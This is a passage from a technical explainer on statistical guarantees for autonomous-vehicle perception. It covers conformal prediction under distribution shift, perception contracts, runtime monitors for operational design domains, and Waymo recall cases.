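and α is the permitted failure rate. With 99 encounters and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 m, a pedestrian at an estimated 20 m gets an interval from 18.2 m to 21.8 m. The probability that such an interval contains the truth is its *prediction coverage*, which is unrelated to the share of a domain that tests have reached.

The method works because of a fact about ranks, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses to prove the result for a single group of data. Suppose the 99 old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the technique makes no assumptions about the model. A poor distance estimator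 gets wide intervals, but they still contain the true distance 90% of the time. Exchangeability fails, however, if the old encounters were on dry days and the new one is in rain.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that a calibration set of 1,000 examples typically gives a true coverage between 88% and 92%. Coverage varies much more with small sets. By the paper's formula, a set of 50 has a 43% chance of giving coverage below 90% and an 11% chance of giving coverage below 85%.

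*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which must hold for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. With 50 encounters, the ordinary rule for 90% coverage uses the 46th smallest error. To be at least 95% confident of that coverage, engineers must use the 49th.

### A threshold for missed objects

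A detector has no distance error for a pedestrian it misses, so it needs a different rule. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious. For a detector, the loss can be the share of objects it misses in an image. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more of them, so the number of misses can only fall or stay the same. Engineers choose the highest threshold that satisfies

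n/(n + 1) × (average share missed in calibration) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The last term on the left treats the next image as if the detector missed everything in it. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average share missed in those images must be at most 19.2%. In a test on gut polyp images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

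The rule can fail when lowering the threshold can increase the loss, as with a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true loss can then exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for such losses and for systems with several adjustable settings.

### What a radius costs

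A total variation shift of ε lowers guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε, according to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026). To guarantee 90% coverage after such a shift, engineers must therefore calibrate for coverage of 0.9 + ε.

| Total variation radius | Calibration level for 90% coverage | Fewest calibration encounters |
|---|---|---|
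| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.10 | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column follows from a formula for the amount of data needed, derived by Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. With a radius of 0.10, the shift could consist entirely of encounters with errors larger than any the engineers have seen, so only an interval containing every possible distance is sure to reach 90%.

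In their example, Zhao and colleagues predict the height of a simulated F-16 aircraft. The noise in its height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in deployment. They use a radius of 0.142, so a target of 80% requires calibrating at about 94%. In 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights, ordinary calibration fell short of 80%, and the robust version reached it. But they estimated the radius by comparing errors from both noise levels, which a manufacturer cannot do before release.

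Comparing errors is much easier than comparing images. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating total variation impractical without the two probability densities. Engineers can estimate a density for a single number, such as a distance error, and Zhao and colleagues note that the shift in any such number is never larger than the shift in the data it is calculated from. But calculating errors requires the true distances.

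Total variation can still be needlessly strict for errors because it counts a change in the probability of any set of errors, while coverage depends only on whether an error exceeds the margin. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest change in the probability that an error is at or below any one value. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, rounding them to the nearest centimetre produces a total variation distance of 1 but a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of only 0.005. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which bounds based on total variation cannot establish 90% coverage for any interval, while bounds based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can.

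A third approach separates small changes in every error from large changes in a few. Long and colleagues point out that conformal prediction corrects the calibration level, whereas distributionally robust optimization adds a distance to the margin. Rahaman and colleagues quote a rule that does both. Suppose a dirty lens adds up to 0.5 m to every error, and 3% of encounters also change in unknown ways. The engineers would calibrate at about 93% instead of 90% and then add 0.5 m to the margin.

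For risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a much looser bound, the sum of the total variation distances between the new image and each calibration image. With 1,000 calibration images and a distance of 0.001 from each, the bound allows the miss rate to rise by 100 percentage points. If the new image is independent of the calibration images, the miss rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points.

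### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues applied risk control to YOLOv8x, an object detector, without changing it. They allowed it to miss up to 20% of the objects in an image, on average. They used DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, with 256 usable images of fog, 187 of rain, 243 of sand and 203 of snow. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on a random half of the images and tested on the other half, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.

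They also used BDD100K, a larger set of driving images, which they divided by weather and time of day.

| Data | Threshold | Share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | Not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separate | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Set on clear days | 28% to 36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

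The single threshold for DAWN exceeded the miss budget in fog in 98% of the trials, although its misses were within budget on average across the collection. Separate thresholds for each condition fixed this by allowing more false alarms where the detector was weak. At night, the number of false alarms was very high. A braking system could not react to 117 false objects in one image, so other software would have to discard nearly all of them.

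These results support separate calibration, but the test was easy because both halves of the fog images were drawn at random from the same collection, which made them close to exchangeable by design. In a new city, with a different camera and different fog, the miss rate could still exceed the budget. The loss also gives every image equal weight and pools pedestrians with vehicles and two-wheelers, so the detector could miss well over 20% of pedestrians and still pass.

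The detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at the lowest threshold the researchers used, so collecting more calibration images would not let it meet a budget as strict as 10%.

The car also has to identify the weather to choose a threshold, and the researchers' camera-only estimators could not isolate fog. The researchers therefore propose a second method that needs no weather label. A separate model estimates the probability that each detection is real, and the user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system keeps a detection if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%.

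This method does not yet have a separate guarantee for each kind of weather. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the detections near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the model's probabilities were too low and the system would discard objects it should keep. Taylor and colleagues plan to apply risk control to λ separately for each condition, which would restore the guarantee but require a weather label again. They also found that weather-specific thresholds barely changed the combined penalty for misses and false alarms, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.03 times its value with one threshold, so the reason to use separate thresholds is the guarantee.

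### A generator in place of cells

Rahaman and colleagues give the generator mentioned earlier an observable parameter, such as traffic density, as an input, which avoids dividing conditions into classes. The generator is a *conditional diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. It produces samples of the error in predicting where other road users will go, which is faster than generating their whole paths.

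At each time step, the car measures the parameter, and the model generates several hundred errors for that value. The software computes the conformal margin from these errors and adds a radius to cover the model's own inaccuracy. It then plans a path that stays outside a circle with the combined radius around each predicted position. The score for each run is its largest scaled error over all times and road users, so a single margin covers them all.

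The researchers tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. Ten environments differed in how far sideways the obstacles were heading. The parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The test didn't involve traffic density or weather. Five environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. The target was 90% coverage.

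| Calibration data | Added radius | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | None | Frequent safety violations when the car couldn't replan |
| Generated for the measured parameter | None | Some violations when the car couldn't replan |
| Generated for the measured parameter | Estimated from data in the test environment | 90% target met and near-perfect safety in all ten |
| Generated for the measured parameter | Calculated from a formula | 90% target met and near-perfect safety in all ten |

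Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that the margins were right. Matching the generated data to the environment was not enough without a radius. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning a path took less than 0.5 seconds per step. That limit is four times the simulation's 0.125-second step, so it doesn't show that the planner could keep up in a real car.

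The researchers estimated the radius from data in each environment, without using the declared limits. For the first estimate, they compared generated errors with a few real ones from the test environment. For the second, they used a formula that depends on how accurately the diffusion model removes noise from a small set of held-out real errors. The formula bounds a kind of average distance between generated and real errors, but the planner's margin has to cover the largest distance, which can be large even when the average is small.

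For an environment with no data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar environments they have seen. This is reasonable for a traffic density of 15 cars per kilometre if the engineers have data for 10 and 20, but not for a density of 60. If pooling isn't possible, they suggest treating the radius as a tunable parameter, which gives up the guarantee unless someone can justify the chosen value.

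### One large radius or many small ones

The earlier four-cell example shows how much coverage separate calibration can preserve. Rainy nights make up 5% of the test encounters and up to 20% of those in operation, an exposure shift of 0.15. Suppose engineers calibrate the distance intervals on all the data together and reach 90% coverage. The intervals could fail on every rainy night and still contain the true distance in 94.7% of other encounters, for 90% overall. When rainy nights rise to 20% of encounters, coverage falls to 0.80 × 94.7% = 75.8%. The general bound for a radius of 0.15 is 75%, only 0.8 percentage points lower.

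No calibration level on the pooled data can guarantee 90% coverage with that radius. If the engineers instead calibrate to 90% in each of the four cells, and nothing changes within the cells, coverage stays at least 90% however exposure shifts among them. The intervals are also only as wide as each cell requires, whereas a pooled margin for a radius of 0.09 would use the 99th percentile of errors even on dry days.

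Some methods fall between these two strategies. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives calibration data less weight the more their distribution is thought to differ from that of the new encounter. Giving no weight to data from other weather is the same as calibrating separately for each kind of weather. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights by comparing training data with a small sample from deployment. In the four-cell example, rainy nights would get a weight of 4 and dry days a weight of 0.79. Weighting assumes that the same input still has the same correct label, and its guarantee holds on average over one expected mix of conditions, not within each cell.

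#### Rare cells

Calibrating each cell separately with a miss budget of 1% requires at least 99 images per cell, even if the detector misses nothing. If rainy nights make up 5% of encounters, engineers who sample by frequency must collect about 1,980 images to get 99 from rainy nights. In a cell with fewer than 99, the rule defaults to the most cautious setting, which may mean keeping every possible detection.

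#### Boundaries between cells

The car may also put an encounter in the wrong cell. If it mistakes fog for clear weather, it applies a threshold that nobody calibrated for fog. Engineers can reduce this problem by sorting the calibration images with the same weather estimator that the car will use. The guarantee then holds for images the car labels as fog, as long as the estimator makes the same mix of mistakes in operation. It doesn't hold for real fog, because the car will label some of it as clear.

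Another remedy is to use the lowest of the separate thresholds in all weather. The car then needs no weather label, and every cell stays within budget because a lower threshold can't increase misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same reasoning to control several risks with one setting. However, the car raises more false alarms than necessary on clear days, which could be serious if the lowest threshold is one that produces 117 false alarms per image at night.

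#### Exchangeability within a cell

Even with correct labels, the guarantee for a cell requires its encounters to be exchangeable with its calibration data. Fog can persist for hours, so all the images from one drive may come from the thickest fog in the "fog" cell. The miss rate could average 19% over all foggy images but be 40% on that drive. Engineers could split the cell by visibility, but each smaller cell would have less data, making it harder to check Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis that the failure rate is the same throughout a cell.

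Residual shift also breaks exchangeability, and splitting the cell by weather doesn't help, so engineers need a radius within each cell. For a total variation radius of 0.02, they would calibrate at 92% to guarantee 90%, which is possible with as few as 12 encounters per cell. This is a much smaller adjustment than a radius of 0.15 around the pooled data would require, but engineers still have to justify the 0.02 with evidence about the residual shift.

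## Finding and enforcing the conditions a system tolerates

Engineers can start from a declared domain and estimate how often a detector fails within it. They can also work backwards, by calculating how large a perception error the controller can tolerate and then looking for the conditions in which errors stay that small. Those conditions become the operating limits, and a monitor has to detect when the vehicle leaves them.

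### From a safe controller to tolerable errors

The main tool for finding and enforcing these conditions is the perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a prototype system that lands an aircraft by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The reference approach starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and must break off the landing if it leaves them.

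Let M(x) be the set of acceptable estimates when the true state is x. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every permitted environment, the system's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the aircraft stays inside the boxes whichever estimates in M(x) the controller receives.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder. Li and colleagues use a ball around a typical estimate as M(x) and choose its radius so that a required share of sampled estimates falls inside. This radius measures estimation error, unlike the radius of an ambiguity set, which measures a distance between distributions.

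*Reachability analysis* checks correctness by calculating a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach at each moment. Suppose the aircraft is up to 2 m to either side of its path and the estimate can be wrong by 1 m. The controller may then steer as if the aircraft were up to 3 m off the path, and the software calculates every position this could lead to at the next step.

If the region stays inside the boxes, the contract is correct. If it ever lies entirely outside its box, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If it lies only partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments with large estimation errors, fits a new contract and repeats the analysis.

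### Light conditions for a landing

Li and colleagues varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on their simulator's scale, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway from about −6° to 34°. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a correct contract for a small region of starting positions, 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. Many of the conditions it removed had ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15.

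It also removed a small region of nearly normal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, with the sun at about 14° to 23°. Glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. At the same sun angles, the system worked well in much dimmer ambient light, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun compensated for it. An ODD with separate ranges for ambient light and sun angle could not describe this set of conditions. Standard ODD formats allow combined limits, such as the earlier rule linking speed to rain, but engineers must first find the region where glare causes failures.

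In simulation, all 30 random landings under the remaining conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions left them. When the researchers widened the starting range to 30 m long and 40 m high, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 test landings from it failed. In tests with different levels of fog and light, a racing drone completed all 20 flights under the conditions the algorithm kept and failed 19 of 20 under others.

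### What 90% conformance proves

The safety proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract. Li and colleagues aimed for 90% in the landing study and 70% for the drone, because real perception systems rarely conform perfectly. To estimate the share to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they use

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 1 percentage point and δ = 0.1%, the formula gives about 34,500 samples. The study used 40,000, of which 92.4% conformed, enough to claim that the true conforming share is at least 90%. But the formula applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, and this contract was fitted to the same samples. Engineers would need a fresh sample to justify the claim.

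The 90% also refers to individual estimates rather than whole landings. The 30 simulated landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed. An average of about 14 estimates per landing did not conform, so the proof covers few complete landings. The aircraft landed safely all 30 times, but this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. To support a claim about landings, engineers should count a landing as conforming only if all its estimates conform. By the earlier zero-failure formula, 299 conforming landings in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of landings break the contract. The interval models that Peper and colleagues use don't require perfect conformance, because they use the probability of each estimate to calculate the probability of a safe run.

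Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. Like the detector's average miss rate, the conformance rate can change with the mix of permitted conditions. So although the backward approach finds better limits, estimating a conformance rate within them still requires an exposure distribution or a separate measurement in each cell.

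### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A moving car can't check a perception contract directly, because it has no access to its true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore uses the contract in reverse. From each estimate, the method finds all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. Suppose distance estimates can be up to 10% too low or 15% too high. If the car estimates that a pedestrian is 20 m away, the true distance is between 20/1.15 = 17.4 m and 20/0.9 = 22.2 m, and the car brakes as if the distance were 17.4 m.

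The researchers tested this on simulated cruise control, using all 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was missing from the set of plausible states. The researchers had learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, and on test data 91.2% of the sets contained the true state. One controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none, even though all three used the same perception software. The conditions a car tolerates therefore depend on its controller as well as its perception software, and engineers should recalculate them when either changes.

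### Learning to predict an exit

Reachability analysis requires a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe how to learn a monitor from simulations instead. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A typical requirement is that the aircraft should not be more than 2.5 m off the line for more than 10 time steps.

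Engineers write a program that generates random situations, with different times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. They simulate the aircraft in each one and record how close it comes to breaking the requirement, which lets the software focus on situations likely to produce failures. They then cut the recordings into short windows and label each one by whether the aircraft stays safe for a set time afterwards, called the *prediction horizon*. The horizon has to be long enough for a pilot or backup system to take over.

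The monitor may use only quantities that the aircraft can measure reliably. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest weather and time of day, and advise against using the camera images and the network's own output, which may be unreliable in exactly the situations that matter. Finally, a learning algorithm fits a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from these measurements.

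Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tested a later variant in which engineers look for counterexamples (the monitor's mistakes, including missed dangers and false alarms), add them to the training data and retrain the monitor. In three simulated scenarios, a car had to avoid a parked car and braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The decision trees left very few collisions and had a stable alarm rate in simple scenarios, but they overfitted in more complex ones and raised far more alarms than there were collisions.

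Under the formal definition behind these monitors, a sequence of measurements belongs to the domain only if every run that could produce it stays safe up to the prediction horizon. If the detector can miss a pedestrian in high-visibility clothing and the monitor doesn't measure clothing, the definition excludes every night drive on which such a pedestrian might appear. A learned monitor is less strict than the definition because it learns from simulated runs. If none of those runs includes such clothing, the monitor can classify all those drives as safe.

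A monitor can also choose a controller to suit the conditions, as the detector in the previous section used a separate threshold for each kind of weather. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to pick the controller least likely to break a safety requirement in the current conditions, and to switch to a verified backup if none is safe enough. Their guarantee limits the gap in failure probability between the chosen controller and the best available one. The limit applies to the worst condition, so it doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs.

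The method assumes that each controller's failure probability follows a logistic curve in the measured conditions, so the probability can only rise or only fall as one measurement increases. A logistic curve fitted directly to ambient light and sun angle could not represent the glare failures in the landing study, where the system worked at lower and higher sun angles but failed in between.

### Checking declared limits on the move

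If engineers already have a written ODD, a vehicle can check its limits directly. VeriODD, Rafie and colleagues' solver-based tool, compares a description of the current situation with the ODD. They timed it on batches of 10 to 5,000 situations, using ODDs with six and 1,000 variables, and the total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Its 145 unit tests compare the generated formulas with the expected ones, which is evidence that the tool translates an ODD correctly, but not that the ODD's limits are safe.

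A check of the current situation can detect that a system has left its ODD only after it happens. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak check the states an aircraft could reach next. They give each sensor or learned component its own ODD. For example, a laser altimeter works up to 30 m above the ground and a satellite-based one from 15 m to 1,000 m. Software switches on enough components that at least one will be within its ODD in every possible next state. An aircraft could switch between two person detectors in the same way, one trained on low-altitude images and the other on high-altitude images, without anyone having to train and certify a combined model. The method works only if the list of possible next states is correct and each state lies within at least one component's ODD.

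### Three kinds of monitor compared

As Hodge and colleagues point out, guarantees of safety don't hold outside an ODD, but a model can also fail inside it, so a domain check catches only some errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three kinds of check on a network that finds runways in landing images:

- The *domain check* rejects images taken outside a permitted range of positions and orientations. The full ODD also requires clear daylight, but the data set had no weather records.
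- The *out-of-distribution check* rejects images whose brightness, saturation, level of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- The *model check* compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported a false one.

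| Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them. The paper emphasises that the checks complement each other, since together they caught almost half the errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 8.2%. Among the images that the system still used, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the out-of-distribution check to the other two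 didn't lower that rate.

The model check did best on its own, which supports the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. A network can still make a correct prediction on an unfamiliar image. The landing study also concludes that these monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

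### Undetected exits

A monitor enters the bound on the failure rate through one extra term. If the vehicle always reaches safety after a detected exit, every failure happens either inside the permitted conditions or after an exit that the monitor missed. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(failure while inside) + P(undetected exit)

An alarm that comes too late counts as a missed exit. Cluitmans notes that a car can still crash after a correct alarm because braking takes time. If the backup can fail for other reasons, engineers must also add the probability of those failures.

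In the four-cell example, the guaranteed miss rate inside the domain was 3.85%, assuming no residual shift. Suppose 3% of encounters take place outside the domain, for instance in rain above 7.6 mm/h, and the monitor detects 90% of these in time. The bound on the overall miss rate is then

0.97 × 3.85% + 0.03 × 10% = 3.73% + 0.30% = 4.03%

Without a monitor, the car would continue in all these encounters and might miss every pedestrian, so the bound would be 3.73% + 3% = 6.73%.

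The claim that the monitor catches 90% of exits from the operational design domain needs separate evidence. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10%, engineers need to observe 29 exits without a miss. Exits occur in 3% of encounters, so collecting 29 in normal driving would take about 970 encounters, but engineers can create them faster with artificial rain.

Test exits must also resemble real ones. Suppose the monitor catches every cloudburst but misses half the exits in rain just above the limit. If those borderline cases make up 20% of exits, it misses 10% of all exits. In a town where they make up 60%, it misses 30%, and the bound rises to 4.63%. Exposure shift thus affects the undetected-exit term too. A safety margin can reduce these misses. With a rain sensor accurate to within 1 mm/h, an alarm set at 6.6 mm/h catches every exit above 7.6 mm/h, but it also stops the car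 in some permitted rain.

### What a domain monitor cannot see

A monitor that reads only declared parameters raises an alarm with probability a(z), where z is the list of measured conditions. Its overall alarm rate is the average of a(z) over the exposure distribution ν, so it doesn't depend on K'(x|z), the distribution of camera images under those conditions. If the lens gets dirty or pedestrians change their clothes while the weather, light and speed stay the same, the alarm rate doesn't change, however many pedestrians the detector misses.

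Allowing for a residual shift of up to 0.02 raises the bound in the example from 4.03% to 5.97%. A perfect domain monitor would remove the 0.30 percentage points that come from undetected exits, but not the 1.94 that come from residual shift.

The runway study tested this problem directly by adding blur, noise, fog and brightness changes to the images while leaving the recorded positions and orientations unchanged, so the domain check couldn't detect any of the corruption. Fog and brightness could become declared parameters if the aircraft measured them, but blur and noise from a faulty camera are residual shift.

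Monitors that examine the image can detect some of these changes. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-distribution check caught them all by rejecting every image. The model check caught errors on only 4.7% of images. Under a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the two checks together caught fewer than a third of those errors.

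Changes to a small part of an image are even harder to detect with whole-image statistics. Suppose a pedestrian who fills 0.5% of an image changes from a dark coat with brightness 0.2 to a reflective one with brightness 0.9. The image's average brightness rises by only 0.0035, so a check on that average would almost certainly accept the image, even if the detector no longer recognises the pedestrian.

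## Conditions inside the domain that were never modelled

Engineers can leave a condition out of their model in several ways, and the remedy depends on how they missed it.

| Omission | Example | How engineers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute missing from the list | Pedestrians' clothing | Trials in new places; other operators' incident reports |
| A listed attribute with too few divisions | "Rain", with no entry for the depth of water on the road | Comparing failures within one cell |
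| A rare interaction | A power cut that disables traffic lights and phone networks together | Tests of combinations |
| A world that changed after testing | A lane that closed after the company made its map | Fresh map data and field monitoring |

Engineers can refine a coarse division or test a combination using attributes they already know about, but they can't account for a missing attribute until someone notices it. A list of attributes that was adequate at release can also become inadequate when the world changes.

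Long checklists help with known gaps. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed factors they had found relevant to validating self-driving cars, as a starting point for a public master list. The road users and objects include parades, street dining, farm equipment, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. The events include civilians directing traffic and people reserving parking spaces with chairs. A summary in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* mentions two less obvious entries, how fresh the map data are and how often rare but permitted things such as toll booths and police stops should occur.

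Koopman and Fratrik think any such list is probably incomplete. Listing a condition also doesn't mean that a car can handle it. Their lists include construction crews and people directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on one day in November 2026, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals.

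### Three cases from robotaxis

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) for California covers every type of road, every speed limit, every hour and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". It excludes only driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road. The California Department of Motor Vehicles had earlier approved the cars only for roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and for rain and light fog. Under the newer text, almost anything unexpected on a road in the service area is inside the domain.

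#### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The power cut also took out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

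The power cut was inside the declared domain, which doesn't mention signals or phone coverage, although the ISO 34503 vocabulary has an entry for connectivity. Waymo's procedure for dark signals had worked in smaller outages, but this time there was trouble because many cars met them at once. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars, and a power cut raises the number of requests from 5 a minute to 30. The backlog then grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to answer. Testing one car at 10,000 dark signals would never reveal this backlog.

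Waymo paused the service during the outage. It then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively, and said it would revise its emergency procedures. But in its August 2026 statement, Waymo notes that its description of the domain has not changed since March 2025, except for the geographic area.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The car therefore perceived the hazard, at least in part, but responded wrongly.

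The California statement doesn't apply in Texas, but the recall report shows that the road was within Waymo's limits. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, so those conditions had been permitted until then. It made the change through weather-related controls and changes to its maps.

A month later, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car needed recovery and the water held up "a handful" of others, according to AJC (2026), the city's newspaper. The Next Web reported that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert, so a control that relied partly on those alerts had no alert to act on. The new limit restricted driving in certain weather, but the hazard was the depth of the water, and a burst water main can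 flood a street on a dry day. Waymo didn't answer when AJC asked how its cars would respond to a burst main. In California, the August 2026 statement still permits driving in all rain. Waymo reserves the right to tighten its operating parameters at any time, so the domain it declares can be much wider than the conditions in which it drives.

#### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to cars failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The case therefore involves both a changed road and an interaction between hazards. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated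 its software from 16 June and began returning to them on 25 June.

The fix did not prevent 11 more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 9 November, though Rivers reports no collisions or injuries. On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The declared domain had explicitly included freeways. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

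### Estimating the share of unseen conditions

Engineers can estimate how often unseen conditions will occur without knowing what they are. The method is *Good-Turing estimation*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose engineers record 10,000 independent encounters, sort them into condition types, and find 12 types that occurred exactly once. The estimated share of future encounters that will belong to unseen types is

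N₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.12%

where N₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of encounters. To see why, remove one encounter from the records and ask whether its type still appears among the rest. For 12 of the 10,000 encounters it doesn't. Each of those 12 would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

An estimate is not a bound. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

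unseen share ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 95% confidence this gives 0.12% + 9.23% = 9.35%, which is 78 times the estimate. The formula has to hold for any set of types and any frequencies, and the added term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Splitting the data gives a much better figure. The engineers make their list of types from the first 5,000 encounters, then count how many of the second 5,000 belong to types not on the list. If they find 10, an ordinary 95% upper limit for a proportion is 0.34%, about three times the Good-Turing estimate. The share still unseen after all 10,000 encounters can only be smaller. Even if the detector misses every pedestrian in an unseen type of condition, these conditions add at most 0.34 percentage points to its miss rate. That limit is tolerable beside the 3.85% in the four-cell example, but useless for a target of one accident in 10 million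 km.

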